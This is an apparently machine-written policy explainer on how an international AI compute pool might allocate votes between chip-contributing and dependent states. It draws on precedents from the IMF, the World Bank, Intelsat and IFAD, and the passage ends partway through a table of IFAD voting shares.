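# Voting rules for an international AI compute pool: votes by contribution or one state, one vote

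## What a shared compute pool would have to vote on

An international compute pool is a stock of AI computing capacity that several states supply or pay for and allocate jointly. A few states, the contributors, hold most of the world's advanced AI chips and would supply a substantial share of the pool's chips or money. Most others, the dependent states, hold almost none and would rely on the pool for access. A founding treaty would have to settle how the two groups vote. Under one state, one vote, Chad's vote would count as much as that of the United States. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually according to what they contribute, and the United States could outvote most of the world. International organisations have used both rules, and many mixtures of them, for about a century.

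### Compute and the case for pooling it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. The OECD defines it as the specialised hardware and software that AI models require for training (building the model) and inference (running the finished model). Engineers measure compute in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). To compare chips of different strength, they convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

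The economic case for a pool starts with how training and inference costs differ. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, so each country can pay for its own, but training a leading model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the computing cluster behind the leading training run will cost about $20 billion by 2028, more than most mid-sized economies would spend alone. They want these economies to share the cost. They argue that states that neither build frontier models nor join others in doing so must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weakened by going without.

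A pool could also serve poorer countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare a shared stock of compute to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that several states fund together. Users would get access based on criteria such as their location or whether their work benefits low- and middle-income countries. Members could reach the chips over the internet, as cloud customers do now, and the pool's operator could raise, lower or withdraw that access at any time. A state whose hospitals or ministries rely on the pool would therefore have reason to care who directs the operator.

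A global cap on AI development would make the pool's votes matter more. Miotti (2023) drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

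Without a cap, a state that dislikes the pool's decisions can leave and buy its own chips, if it has the money and a willing seller. Under a cap of this kind, it could build only what the agreement permits, so leaving would be less useful and a vote inside the pool more valuable. Access would also be a reason for states to join. Scher and colleagues list AI infrastructure among the benefits that could persuade reluctant governments to sign, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining.

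### Who holds the compute now

*Geopolitics of AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated on 27 October 2026, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China holds about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

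Older figures that still circulate give the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues use these figures, which come from a count of chip clusters that Epoch AI made in May 2025. That count caught only part of the stock. The blueprint's totals for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, whereas Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), gives a world total of 17.1 million. The world's stock has grown 3.3-fold each year, which explains some of the difference but not most of it. The customs figures are the better guide, and the two methods agree closely on the American share.

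That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute capacity, according to Brookings. For supercomputers in general, the World Bank found that middle-income countries other than China and India had 48% of the world's people and 1% of the capacity of the top 500 machines in June 2025. Some wealthy countries also lack capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation. States like these could contribute a lot of money to a pool but hardly any chips.

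Companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that promises chips to a pool would usually have to buy, rent or requisition them first. A country may also host a data centre that it does not control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 data centres outside the United States and concludes that hosting a foreign-run facility does not secure a country's digital sovereignty. If an American firm operates a data centre in Malaysia and places part of it in the pool, the members would have to decide whether Malaysia or the United States gets credit for the contribution.

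### Five decisions

Members would vote on more than what counts as a contribution. They would first have to decide which states may join and whether new members must accept inspections or safety rules. They would also have to set contributions, and update them often. If the pool grew as fast as the world's stock of compute, a member that added nothing for two years would be left with about a tenth of its original share of the chips.

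The pool would exist to divide compute among its members. They could vote on each share or adopt an allocation formula, a published calculation that sets the shares without separate votes. They would also need a procedure for suspending a member, which might take away its vote, its compute or both, and they would decide on changes to the rules, including the voting rule itself.

These decisions differ in how often they come up and in how much a state could lose if outvoted, and existing organisations rarely decide them all the same way. The table gives the main terms. Most of its examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its compiler calls a rough note and which relies partly on conversations with language models.

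| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Every member state's vote counts equally | Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote |
| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes, usually according to what they contribute | At ITER, a joint fusion energy project, the EU has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10% |
| Double majority | A decision must win two separate counts | Many decisions of the Council of the EU need 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population |
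| Constituency | A group of states or organisations shares one seat on a governing board | Smaller members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) band together to elect a director |
| Consensus | A decision passes without a vote because no member formally objects | The IMF's Executive Board seeks consensus and rarely takes a formal vote |
| Blocking minority | The smallest group of votes that can stop a decision | Where a decision needs 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can stop it |

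A constituency gives a small state a voice on the board through a shared director, but at the World Bank that director cannot split the group's votes, so a state that disagrees with its partners may have its votes cast against its wishes. Consensus resembles unanimity but requires less of each member, which only has to not object. The size of a blocking minority depends on the voting threshold. Members with 20% of the votes can block a proposal that needs 85%, but not one that needs a simple majority.

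### Different majorities for different decisions

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work Forethought summarises, describe the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off. A high threshold makes decisions slow and hard to reach, while a low one makes it easier for a majority to exploit the members it outvotes. Speed matters more when a wrong decision would do little harm and be easy to reverse, but protecting outvoted members matters more when a wrong decision could ruin one of them.

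Organisations seem to roughly follow this logic. Forethought finds that the strictest rules apply to decisions about money, security or amendments. The World Trade Organization requires two thirds of its members to admit a new one and three quarters to waive an obligation. The World Health Organization requires two thirds to suspend a member or pass a budget. ITER requires unanimity for new members, the budget, changes in cost sharing and amendments, but uses weighted votes for other business. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, decides procedural questions by majority. But its Council must be unanimous to distribute benefits, which is the closest of these decisions to dividing compute.

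Members of a compute pool would have to divide chip-hours every few months, perhaps more often, and a unanimity rule would let any one of them hold up everyone's allocation. An allocation formula avoids this because members negotiate the formula once, then use it to calculate each allocation.

Members would also have to vote on suspensions. If a simple majority is enough, a state could lose its access to compute just by becoming unpopular with the others. If the vote must be unanimous, the accused state could block its own suspension unless it is barred from voting.

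The threshold for changing the rules has to be at least as high as any other threshold in the treaty. If suspension takes 80% of the votes but an amendment takes only 51%, a 51% majority can rewrite the suspension clause and then expel any member it likes.

### Four claims to a vote

Voting rules rest on different ideas of what entitles a state to a vote. The oldest is sovereign equality, the principle that each state is the final authority on its own territory and no other state outranks it. The UN Charter founds the organisation on this principle, and each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Early international organisations required unanimity because governments believed that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state against its will. Equal votes with majority rule are therefore already a compromise, because the outvoted minority must go along. In a compute pool, equal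 votes could let a majority of states that supply nothing direct the chips of the few that supply nearly everything, and those few might never join. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority for this kind of reason, since developing countries would not accept weighted voting. The United States also had other objections to the law of the sea treaty, so the case is suggestive rather than conclusive.

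Contributors also have a claim to influence. They bear the loss if the pool wastes its chips, and votes in proportion to contributions give them a reason to put in more. Weighted voting is common at development banks for this reason. But it gives states that already hold most of the chips authority over everyone else. If votes matched Epoch AI's national shares, the United States could pass any measure alone under a simple majority or a 70% threshold. At 85% it would need partners, and China's 10% would not be enough. (A real pool would hold only what governments put into it, so the shares would differ.) A contributor that controls chip exports can also limit what its rivals contribute, and so hold down their votes. Export controls already help explain why China has so little high-end compute, as 何 reports from Epoch AI's analysis.

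People who must live with a decision should have a part in making it, whether or not they contribute to the pool. A dependent state that loses its compute may suffer far more than a contributor that gives up a few chips. Abecassis and colleagues list ways a state that controls AI systems can hurt those who rely on them, including cutting off access, selectively withholding new capabilities and imposing worse terms of trade. A global cap strengthens the claim of those affected, because a state that agrees not to build for itself has given something up even if it has put no chips into the pool. But it is hard to allocate votes by stake. Almost everyone has some stake in AI, and its size depends on what the pool decides, which is what the vote is meant to settle. Somebody would have to measure the stakes beforehand, and members would fight over the measurement.

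Weighting votes by population would use a number that is easier to agree on. If people matter equally, it is odd that Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, should have as many votes as India, with more than 1.4 billion. But governments would cast these votes, and some governments that don't answer to their people would still gain influence as their populations grew. India and China would also start with over a third of the votes between them, and China is already the second-largest holder of compute.

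### A share of the votes and a share of the compute

A vote gives a state some influence over the pool but does not by itself provide chip-hours, and a treaty can allocate votes and chip-hours by different rules. At the IMF, a member's quota governs both its votes and how much it can normally borrow. Votes in the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, depend mostly on contributions, but its loans and grants go to poor countries that contribute little.

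A pool might work in the same way. A contributor with large data centres at home could hold 40% of the votes and draw no compute from the pool, while a dependent state could hold 0.5% of the votes and receive 3% of the chip-hours under a formula based on population or need. Under one state, one vote, a poor country has as much say as any other but may still get little out of the pool if its people cannot use what it receives. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

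They also warn that powerful states could use shared compute to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. Even a generous share of compute does little to protect a weaker state if the contributors can cancel it by a simple majority. A dependent state with a guaranteed share might accept little voting power on routine business. It would have more reason to insist that it and other dependent states together have enough votes to block decisions on suspension or the formula.

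## 1944 to the 1970s: votes by quota at the IMF and World Bank

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to found the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF would lend foreign currency to governments short of it, and the World Bank would lend for reconstruction and development. The United States and a few others would supply most of the usable money, while most members expected to borrow. The delegates gave every member some votes for being a member and more votes based on its financial contribution, and both institutions still count votes this way.

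### Why the founders mixed equality with shareholding

*British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (Riddle 1943) describes the rival plans for a currency fund that Britain and the United States announced in April 1943. John Maynard Keynes wrote the British plan, and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wrote the American one, which tied votes to contributions. In one version of White's plan, important operations needed 80% of the votes, and the United States expected to hold about 25%, so it could have blocked them alone.

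Buira argues in *A New Voting Structure for the IMF* that equal votes would have caused problems whether members paid equal or unequal amounts. If they had paid equal amounts, the size of the fund would have been limited by what the poorest member could pay. A member's quota is the sum it must pay in, and the founding schedule in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* gave Liberia and Panama the smallest, $500,000 each. If all 44 countries had paid that, the IMF would have started with $22 million instead of $8.8 billion. If members had paid unequal amounts, the large payers would probably have attached conditions to their money, as Buira believes they did at several UN agencies.

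Allocating votes by payment alone would have left a small group of rich countries in control. Buira argues that borrowers would have had little reason to see the fund's conditions as legitimate, and that the controlling group could have used the fund's loans as a tool of foreign policy. The IMF also regulated exchange rates, and those rules bound members that never borrowed. Partly for this reason, the founders thought small countries needed a voice. The same reason would apply to a compute pool that enforced a global cap, because the cap would bind members that never used the pool.

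The compromise gave each member 250 basic votes plus one vote for every $100,000 of quota. Liberia had 5 votes from its quota and 255 in all. The United States, with a quota of $2.75 billion, had 27,750. Its quota was 5,500 times Liberia's, but it had only 109 times as many votes. Basic votes changed the overall balance much less. If every country in the schedule had joined, basic votes would have made up 11% of the total and reduced the United States' share from 31% to 28%.

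Politics shaped the quotas. Buira recounts that Raymond Mikesell, who drafted the American formula in 1943, had to make it produce a ranking that the US President and Secretary of State had already chosen, with the United States first, then Britain, the Soviet Union and China. After many attempts, Mikesell found a mix of national income, gold and dollar holdings, and trade figures that roughly produced this ranking. At the conference, many poorer countries asked for larger quotas and smaller payments in gold. They lost both votes, according to a preface to the conference transcripts from the Cato Institute. The delegates also rejected an Egyptian proposal to give regions such as the Middle East and Latin America their own directors.

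Kaya found in the archives of the International Trade Organization, which was never established, that its American designers preferred equal votes to weighted ones because they thought equal votes better suited the organisation's purposes. They proposed IMF-style weighted votes when the negotiations went against them, then went back to supporting equal votes.

### How the IMF counts votes

Quotas are now in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset and unit of account that the IMF created in 1969. The SDR's value follows a basket of major currencies and stood at $1.30 in December 2024. Article XII of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) contains the voting formula, which has three steps:

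1. Divide the member's quota by SDR 100,000 to get its quota-based votes.
2. Take 5.502% of all the votes in the IMF and divide them equally among the members to get each one's basic votes.
3. Add the two numbers.

IMF members held a total of 5,041,052 votes on 30 April 2025 (IMF, 2025). About 277,000 of these were basic votes, with 1,452 for each of the 191 members. The table compares the largest member with the smallest.

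| | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | SDR 82,994.2 million (about $108 billion) | SDR 2.5 million (about $3.3 million) |
| Quota-based votes | 829,942 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,394 | 1,477 |
| Share of all votes | 16.49% | 0.03% |

Basic votes raise Tuvalu's share of the vote more than fiftyfold, though it is still tiny, and lower the United States' share by less than one percentage point. As quotas grew, basic votes shrank to about 2% of the total, until an amendment fixed them at 5.502%.

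These shares should hold for some time. Members agreed in 2023 to raise all quotas in the same proportion, which would leave the distribution unchanged. The increase was not yet in force in May 2026, when members got another six months to consent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

### Majorities and the American veto

Loans and most policy decisions need only a simple majority of votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The nine largest members (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, India and Russia) hold 50.3% of the votes, so they could outvote the other 182 if they all agreed. The IMF keeps a list of decisions that need a larger majority.

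| Decision | Majority needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and ordinary policy | More than half of the votes cast | No |
| Interest charged on loans; suspending a member's voting rights | 70% of all votes | No |
| Changing quotas; creating SDRs; selling gold; changing the number of Executive Directors | 85% of all votes | Yes |
| Expelling a member | 85% of all votes, held by a majority of governors | Yes |
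| Amending the Articles | 85% of all votes, held by three fifths of members | Yes |

The 70% and 85% thresholds apply to all the votes in the IMF, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If every member except the United States supports a change in quotas, the proposal gets 83.51% and fails. No other country can block a change alone, but small groups can. Japan, Germany and France together hold 15.5%. The original Articles required only 80% to change quotas, and today's American share would be too small to block a change under that rule.

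The veto lets the United States block decisions, though it cannot pass them alone. This matters most for quotas, because the United States can block any change in the voting weights. A member cannot get more votes just by paying in more money. A larger quota needs approval by 85% of the votes, and countries whose shares would shrink take part in that vote. The other members also cannot cut a member's quota, because any change to it requires that member's consent. Members can lend to the IMF on top of their quotas, but these loans do not earn them quota votes. If a compute pool adopted the same rule, a state that had doubled its supply of chips would need its rivals' permission to receive the corresponding votes.

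Small states have more protection against amendments, which need the support of three fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) includes this test and records that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted a reform of the Executive Board by January 2016. With 191 members, any 77 can block an amendment. The 77 smallest hold less than 4% of the votes, so counting members gives them a veto that their quotas could not. But they would have to act together, and the veto does not extend to loans or quotas.

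The IMF also requires different majorities for different penalties. If a member breaks its obligations, a simple majority can bar it from borrowing, but taking away its vote requires 70% and expelling it requires 85%. Under the same rules in a compute pool, a simple majority could cut off a dependent state's chips, the penalty it most needs protection from, even though the state would keep its seat and votes. Requiring a breach first, as the IMF does, offers some protection, but much depends on who decides whether a breach has occurred.

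### Twenty-five Directors for 191 members

Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors normally meet once a year, and each casts their own country's votes. They leave daily business to the Executive Board, which usually meets several times a week. The Board had 24 Directors for many years and now has 25, according to the IMF.

Seven countries (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia) each have their own Director. The other 18 Directors represent constituencies of between two countries (Russia and Syria) and 17. Tuvalu shares a Director with 14 other countries, two of which, Australia and South Korea, together hold 81% of the group's votes. Forty-five African countries share three Directors, who together cast 4.6% of all votes, less than the 5.3% cast by Germany's Director.

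A Director casts all the votes that counted towards his or her election, and must cast them as a unit. Suppose Australia and South Korea favour a loan condition that Tuvalu and its Pacific neighbours oppose. The Director can report the disagreement but cannot cast 95% of the votes for the condition and 5% against. This rule keeps the Board small enough to work, since each meeting would become an assembly of 191 countries if Directors took separate instructions from every one. But it also lets the larger members of a constituency use the votes of the smaller ones. Leech and Leech point out in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* that under bloc voting a member's real influence may differ from its share of the votes.

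Formal votes are rare. The chair normally judges which position has enough votes behind it, and discussion continues until nobody wants to object. Directors can add up the weights beforehand, so a director who would lose has little to gain by forcing a vote. Forethought reports that Stephen Zamora, a legal scholar writing in 1980, found that organisations with weighted votes reach consensus most often. Zamora attributed this to their well-defined tasks, objective criteria for decisions and highly competent staff. A compute pool might have the same advantages when applying an agreed allocation formula, but probably not when deciding whether a member's military research broke the rules.

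Consensus also makes it hard to tell how much the voting weights matter. A loan may pass without objection because everyone supports it, or because the borrower's neighbours oppose it but know they would lose a vote. If a compute pool decided this way, its minutes could show years of agreement without showing whether the dependent states ever influenced a decision.

### One number for payment, votes and borrowing

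According to the reform principles that the IMF (2026) published in April, a member's quota determines how much it must pay the IMF and, together with basic votes, how many votes it has. The IMF also uses the quota to guide decisions on how much the member can borrow and to set its share of new SDRs.

A member's quota limits how much it can ordinarily borrow. To borrow, a member buys foreign currency from the IMF with its own currency, which it must later buy back, normally within five years. Under the Articles, a purchase must not raise the IMF's holdings of a member's currency above 200% of that member's quota, unless the IMF grants a waiver. The IMF also sets its ordinary lending limits as percentages of quota. In 2013, for example, a member could borrow up to 200% of its quota in a year under the IMF's standard arrangements. The IMF can lend more in exceptional cases, as it did to Argentina,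 which drew SDR 9.76 billion in the year to April 2025, about three times its quota.

The voting formula changes when the IMF decides whether to waive its borrowing conditions or declare a member ineligible to borrow. A member then gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that other members have bought, net of repayments, and loses one for every SDR 400,000 it has borrowed. The Articles cap the gain or loss at a quarter of the member's quota-based votes. Argentina, with 33,325 votes, would lose about 8,000. In a compute pool, a similar rule would reduce the votes of the heaviest users when the pool decided whether to relax its limits on use. Contributors would see this as prudent, but the states most exposed to the decision would have less say in it.

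Using a single quota to set contributions, votes and borrowing rights gives governments less reason to exaggerate their claims, because a government that asks for a larger quota must also pay more. The founders saw merit in using one formula for contributions and access, and Buira concedes that separating the two now could make agreement much harder. But Mikesell himself later favoured separating them, and Buira supports this with the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that each policy goal needs its own instrument. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, also suggest separating votes from borrowing limits, though they consider it one of the more politically ambitious reforms.

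A single quota works best when members take turns lending and borrowing. This was partly true in the IMF's first decades. Britain, which then had the second-largest quota, borrowed in 1976. In the year to April 2025, by contrast, 48 countries drew money from the IMF and its trust funds. Together they held about 6% of the votes, and none of them was among the nine largest members.

Compute needs would probably be even more one-sided. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute and would need a pool less than any other state. If a pool let each member draw twice what it put in, a state that supplied 100,000 chips could use 200,000, while a state that supplied ten could use only twenty, even though it might have joined because ten were all it had. Members also cannot return chip-hours the way they repay money. A government that borrows dollars can return them when its exports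 recover, but the pool cannot get back an hour of chip time once it is used, and a state with no chips of its own has nothing to give later in its place.

In 2021 the IMF created about SDR 456 billion and shared it out by quota, giving each member an amount equal to about 96% of its quota. The United States received about SDR 80 billion, or SDR 240 per person, and Chad about SDR 134 million, or SDR 8 per person. The allocation was quick and needed no judgement about individual countries. But a compute pool that used this formula would send most of its chip-hours to countries that already had large data centres.

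A vote that costs every member the same is a heavier burden for a poor country. Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate in *The Global Democratic Deficit* that voting power at the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to GDP. A compute pool that gave members votes in proportion to the chips they contributed would have the same problem.

### The World Bank and its fund for poor countries

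The World Bank began with almost the same voting rule. Each member of its original lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), had 250 votes plus one for each share it held. The Bank's *Articles of Agreement*, reproduced in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, divided its capital of $10 billion into 100,000 shares of $100,000. Members paid only a fifth of this at first, but they also received votes for the rest, which they promised to pay if the Bank could not repay its creditors. A compute pool would similarly have to decide whether a state should receive votes for chips that it promised to hand over only in an emergency.

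A member's shares do not determine how much it can borrow from the Bank. The Bank raises most of its money by selling bonds, and its richest shareholders do not borrow from it. Votes are therefore less closely tied to borrowing than at the IMF. When the Bank increased its capital in 1979, it also offered every member 250 "membership" shares to avoid diluting the votes of small members.

The Bank later added other arms, each with its own shareholding structure, as the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) notes. The table combines Forethought's summary of their rules with the 2025 and 2026 American voting shares from the World Bank's *United States*.

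| Arm and founding year | What it does | American share of votes | Majority needed to amend its articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD, 1944 | Lends mainly to middle-income countries | 16.05% | 85% of votes |
| International Finance Corporation, 1956 | Invests in private firms in developing countries | 17.00% | Three fifths of members with 85% of votes |
| International Development Association (IDA), 1960 | Gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries | 9.56% | Three fifths of members with 80% of votes |
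| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, 1988 | Insures foreign investors against political risks | 14.81% | Two thirds of votes, representing 55% of shares |

The United States can block amendments alone in the first two arms but not in the other two. It can also block an increase in IMF quotas by itself, but raising the IBRD's capital takes only 75% of the votes, so it would need allies with about 9% to stop that. A compute pool's founding treaty could keep the same distribution of votes and still give the largest contributor much less control by requiring a smaller majority.

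The investment guarantee agency's founders designed its voting formula so that developed and developing countries would have equal votes as groups if every member of the World Bank joined. Buira wants a similar split at the IMF, with creditors and potential borrowers each holding about half the votes so that neither side has an automatic majority.

IDA is the closest of the four to a pool for dependent states, because its money goes to countries that contribute little. Donors refill it every few years, and their contributions earn them votes on top of the membership votes every country receives. The fund has worked this way since 1960, which shows that donors will pay for a fund that benefits others, at least when they hold most of the votes.

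Donors to IDA have more influence than their voting shares suggest because IDA regularly needs new money. The United States has less than a tenth of the votes, but it can threaten to contribute less at the next funding round. The IMF depends less on new money because borrowers repay their loans. A compute pool would be more like IDA, since its chips would age and need replacing every few years. States that depend on the pool could win every vote on how to distribute chip-hours, yet have few to distribute a few years later if donors cut their contributions.

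## 1964 to 1990: Intelsat, IFAD and the Montreal Protocol fund

At the IMF and the World Bank, the states that pay in the most money hold most of the votes. Between 1964 and 1990, governments founded three organisations that divided control between funders and users in other ways. Intelsat ran communications satellites and tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) gave equal blocs of votes to industrial, oil-exporting and other developing countries. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its decisions need a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing countries.

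### Intelsat under American control, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a compute pool because its members paid for satellites together and divided the capacity, which they used mostly for telephone calls. The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar structure for advanced AI, explains why the country chose not to. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have undermined both aims. It also needed some foreign cooperation, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

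The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each of 19 countries a quota, which was both its percentage of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. The system was expected to cost $200 million, so the American share was $122 million. Negotiators estimated each country's future use of the system from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

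New members could take no more than 17% of the quotas between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. The United States could therefore pass routine business alone, as long as other members with at least 8.5 votes attended the meeting. This minimum is based on the starting share of 61.0% in the treaty's annex. Forethought gives 60.1%, a share from which the United States could have lost its majority.

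Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and charges, needed 12.5 votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States also had to win over at least one European country. But 8.5 extra votes were enough for certain matters needed to get the first satellites working, if members had not agreed on them within sixty days. So the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but could not stop it if the other three sided with the United States. A compute pool could also put a time limit on vetoes, so that a minority could force the others to negotiate without leaving the chips idle for long.

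### The 1971 agreements: votes by use, with a cap

The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Talks began in 1969, and the new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), opened for signature in August 1971. It needed approval from two thirds of the member states, together holding two thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half the quotas, so it could have blocked the treaty, which ended its control.

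Under the new rules, a member's investment share equalled its share of all use, with a minimum of 0.05% even for a member that used nothing. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March, using the charges each member had paid over the previous six months. A member whose share had grown paid for the increase, and the money went to members whose shares had shrunk. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service. A country that doubled its share of the traffic had to invest more, but it also got more votes. Unlike at the IMF, it did not need the other members' permission.

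Only some uses of Intelsat's satellites earned votes, mainly international calls and domestic calls across oceans or foreign territory. Other domestic traffic increased a member's investment but not its voting power, which limited the advantage of large countries that used the satellites mainly at home.

The votes counted on the Board of Governors, which made most decisions about satellites and money. The board had about twenty seats for the largest investors and for groups of members that pooled their shares. Groups of at least five small members from the same region could claim up to five more seats, however little they had invested.

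No Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the treaty divided any excess equally among the others. If one Governor had 50% and there were 20 others, each of the others would gain half a percentage point. This would double the votes of a Governor with 0.5% but raise a Governor with 10% only to 10.5%.

The Board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, a substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four Governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors, whatever their votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. On a board of 24, for example, 21 Governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

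The 1971 treaty also created an Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those voting. The Assembly acted on treaty amendments and heard members' complaints, but on general policy it could only give views and recommendations, and it could not interfere with the Board's powers. Equal votes had more effect in the Meeting of Signatories, made up of the telecommunications agencies and companies that had invested in the system. The Meeting set general rules for charges and for allotting satellite capacity, but only on the Board's recommendation. In a compute pool, contributors could similarly propose an allocation formula, and all members could vote equally on whether to accept it.

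### How American dominance ended, and Intelsat with it

COMSAT, the company that represented the United States in Intelsat, also managed the satellites at first but gave up that role by 1979. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the American share at 19% in 1996, when Intelsat had 139 members. This was less than half the cap, so by then tying votes to use had reduced American voting power much further than the cap required. It is unclear how much of the fall came from growing traffic elsewhere and how much from American callers switching to undersea cables and private satellites.

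These competitors also weakened Intelsat. It had to cut prices in rich countries to keep customers there, and because it had to charge the same prices everywhere, it cut them in poor countries too, where it had less competition. The end of the Cold War removed the political reason for the United States to support the system, and its members privatised it in 2001. According to GAO, developing countries had resisted restructuring the most, because many feared losing telephone service at reasonable rates. A US Treasury official replied that private companies had never refused to serve any country.

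The treaty organisation survives as a small body called ITSO, which oversees the private company's public service duties. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) lists unresolved funding issues with SES, the company that now owns Intelsat, and debts from the time of Intelsat's bankruptcy. The member states also kept a claim to certain orbital positions, which they call their Common Heritage, but have lost several in recent years. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) describes the latest case, in which the national authority responsible for the position at 177° East asked to cancel the registration four days before an amendment meant to protect such positions took effect. States that depend on a compute pool could face the same difficulty if the contributors sold the data centres and left them with only a treaty.

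### IFAD: one third of the votes for each group

IFAD began work in 1977, when oil exporters had become rich enough to donate. It gives loans and grants for farming and rural development in poor countries. Its founders divided the members into three categories, each with 600 of the 1,800 votes. Category I contained the industrial countries of the OECD, Category II the oil exporters of OPEC, and Category III all other developing countries. The founding agreement, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), required the original members in Categories I and II to contribute, while those in Category III could choose whether to.

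Each category divided its 600 votes differently, as IFAD's *Voting Rights of Member States and Membership of the Executive Board* (2005) sets out. The industrial countries shared 105 votes equally and 495 by contribution. The oil exporters shared 150 equally and 450 by contribution. The other developing countries shared all 600 equally.

The oil exporters were in the strongest position because they were both donors and developing countries. They made up a two-thirds majority with the industrial countries, as donors, and also with the other developing countries.

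This arrangement gave members little reason to pay more. An industrial country that increased its contribution took votes from other industrial countries, but the group's total stayed at 600. A Category III country that contributed got no extra votes. IFAD points out that UN agencies with equal votes can manage without such an incentive because their members must pay an assessed share of the budget. Contributions to IFAD were voluntary, and it had to ask for new ones every few years in funding rounds called replenishments.

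During talks on the fourth replenishment, a special committee met in 1994 to reconsider the rules. It wanted to give all members an incentive to contribute more while keeping an important role for developing countries. The new rules, which took effect in February 1997, abolished the formal categories and divided the votes into membership votes, shared equally among all members, and contribution votes, based on what each has paid. The amended agreement, published in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, applied this split to the original 1,800 votes by counting contributions that the governing council had authorised before 26 January 1995.

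IFAD creates 100 new votes for every $158 million contributed to a replenishment, according to its *Voting Rights*. The former Category III countries, now called List C, must receive a third of the new votes as membership votes. Every country gets the same number of membership votes, so List C's share of the members determines how many IFAD has to create. If List C contained three quarters of the members, 44 of every 100 new votes would be membership votes, and List C would get 33 of those. The other 56 would go to the countries that contributed, including any in List C.

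| Group | Share of votes before 1997 | Share of the original 1,800 votes under the new rule | Share of all votes, May 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries (List A) | 33.3% | 41.8% | 45.0% |
| Oil exporters (List B) | 33.3% | 21.5% | 17.1% |
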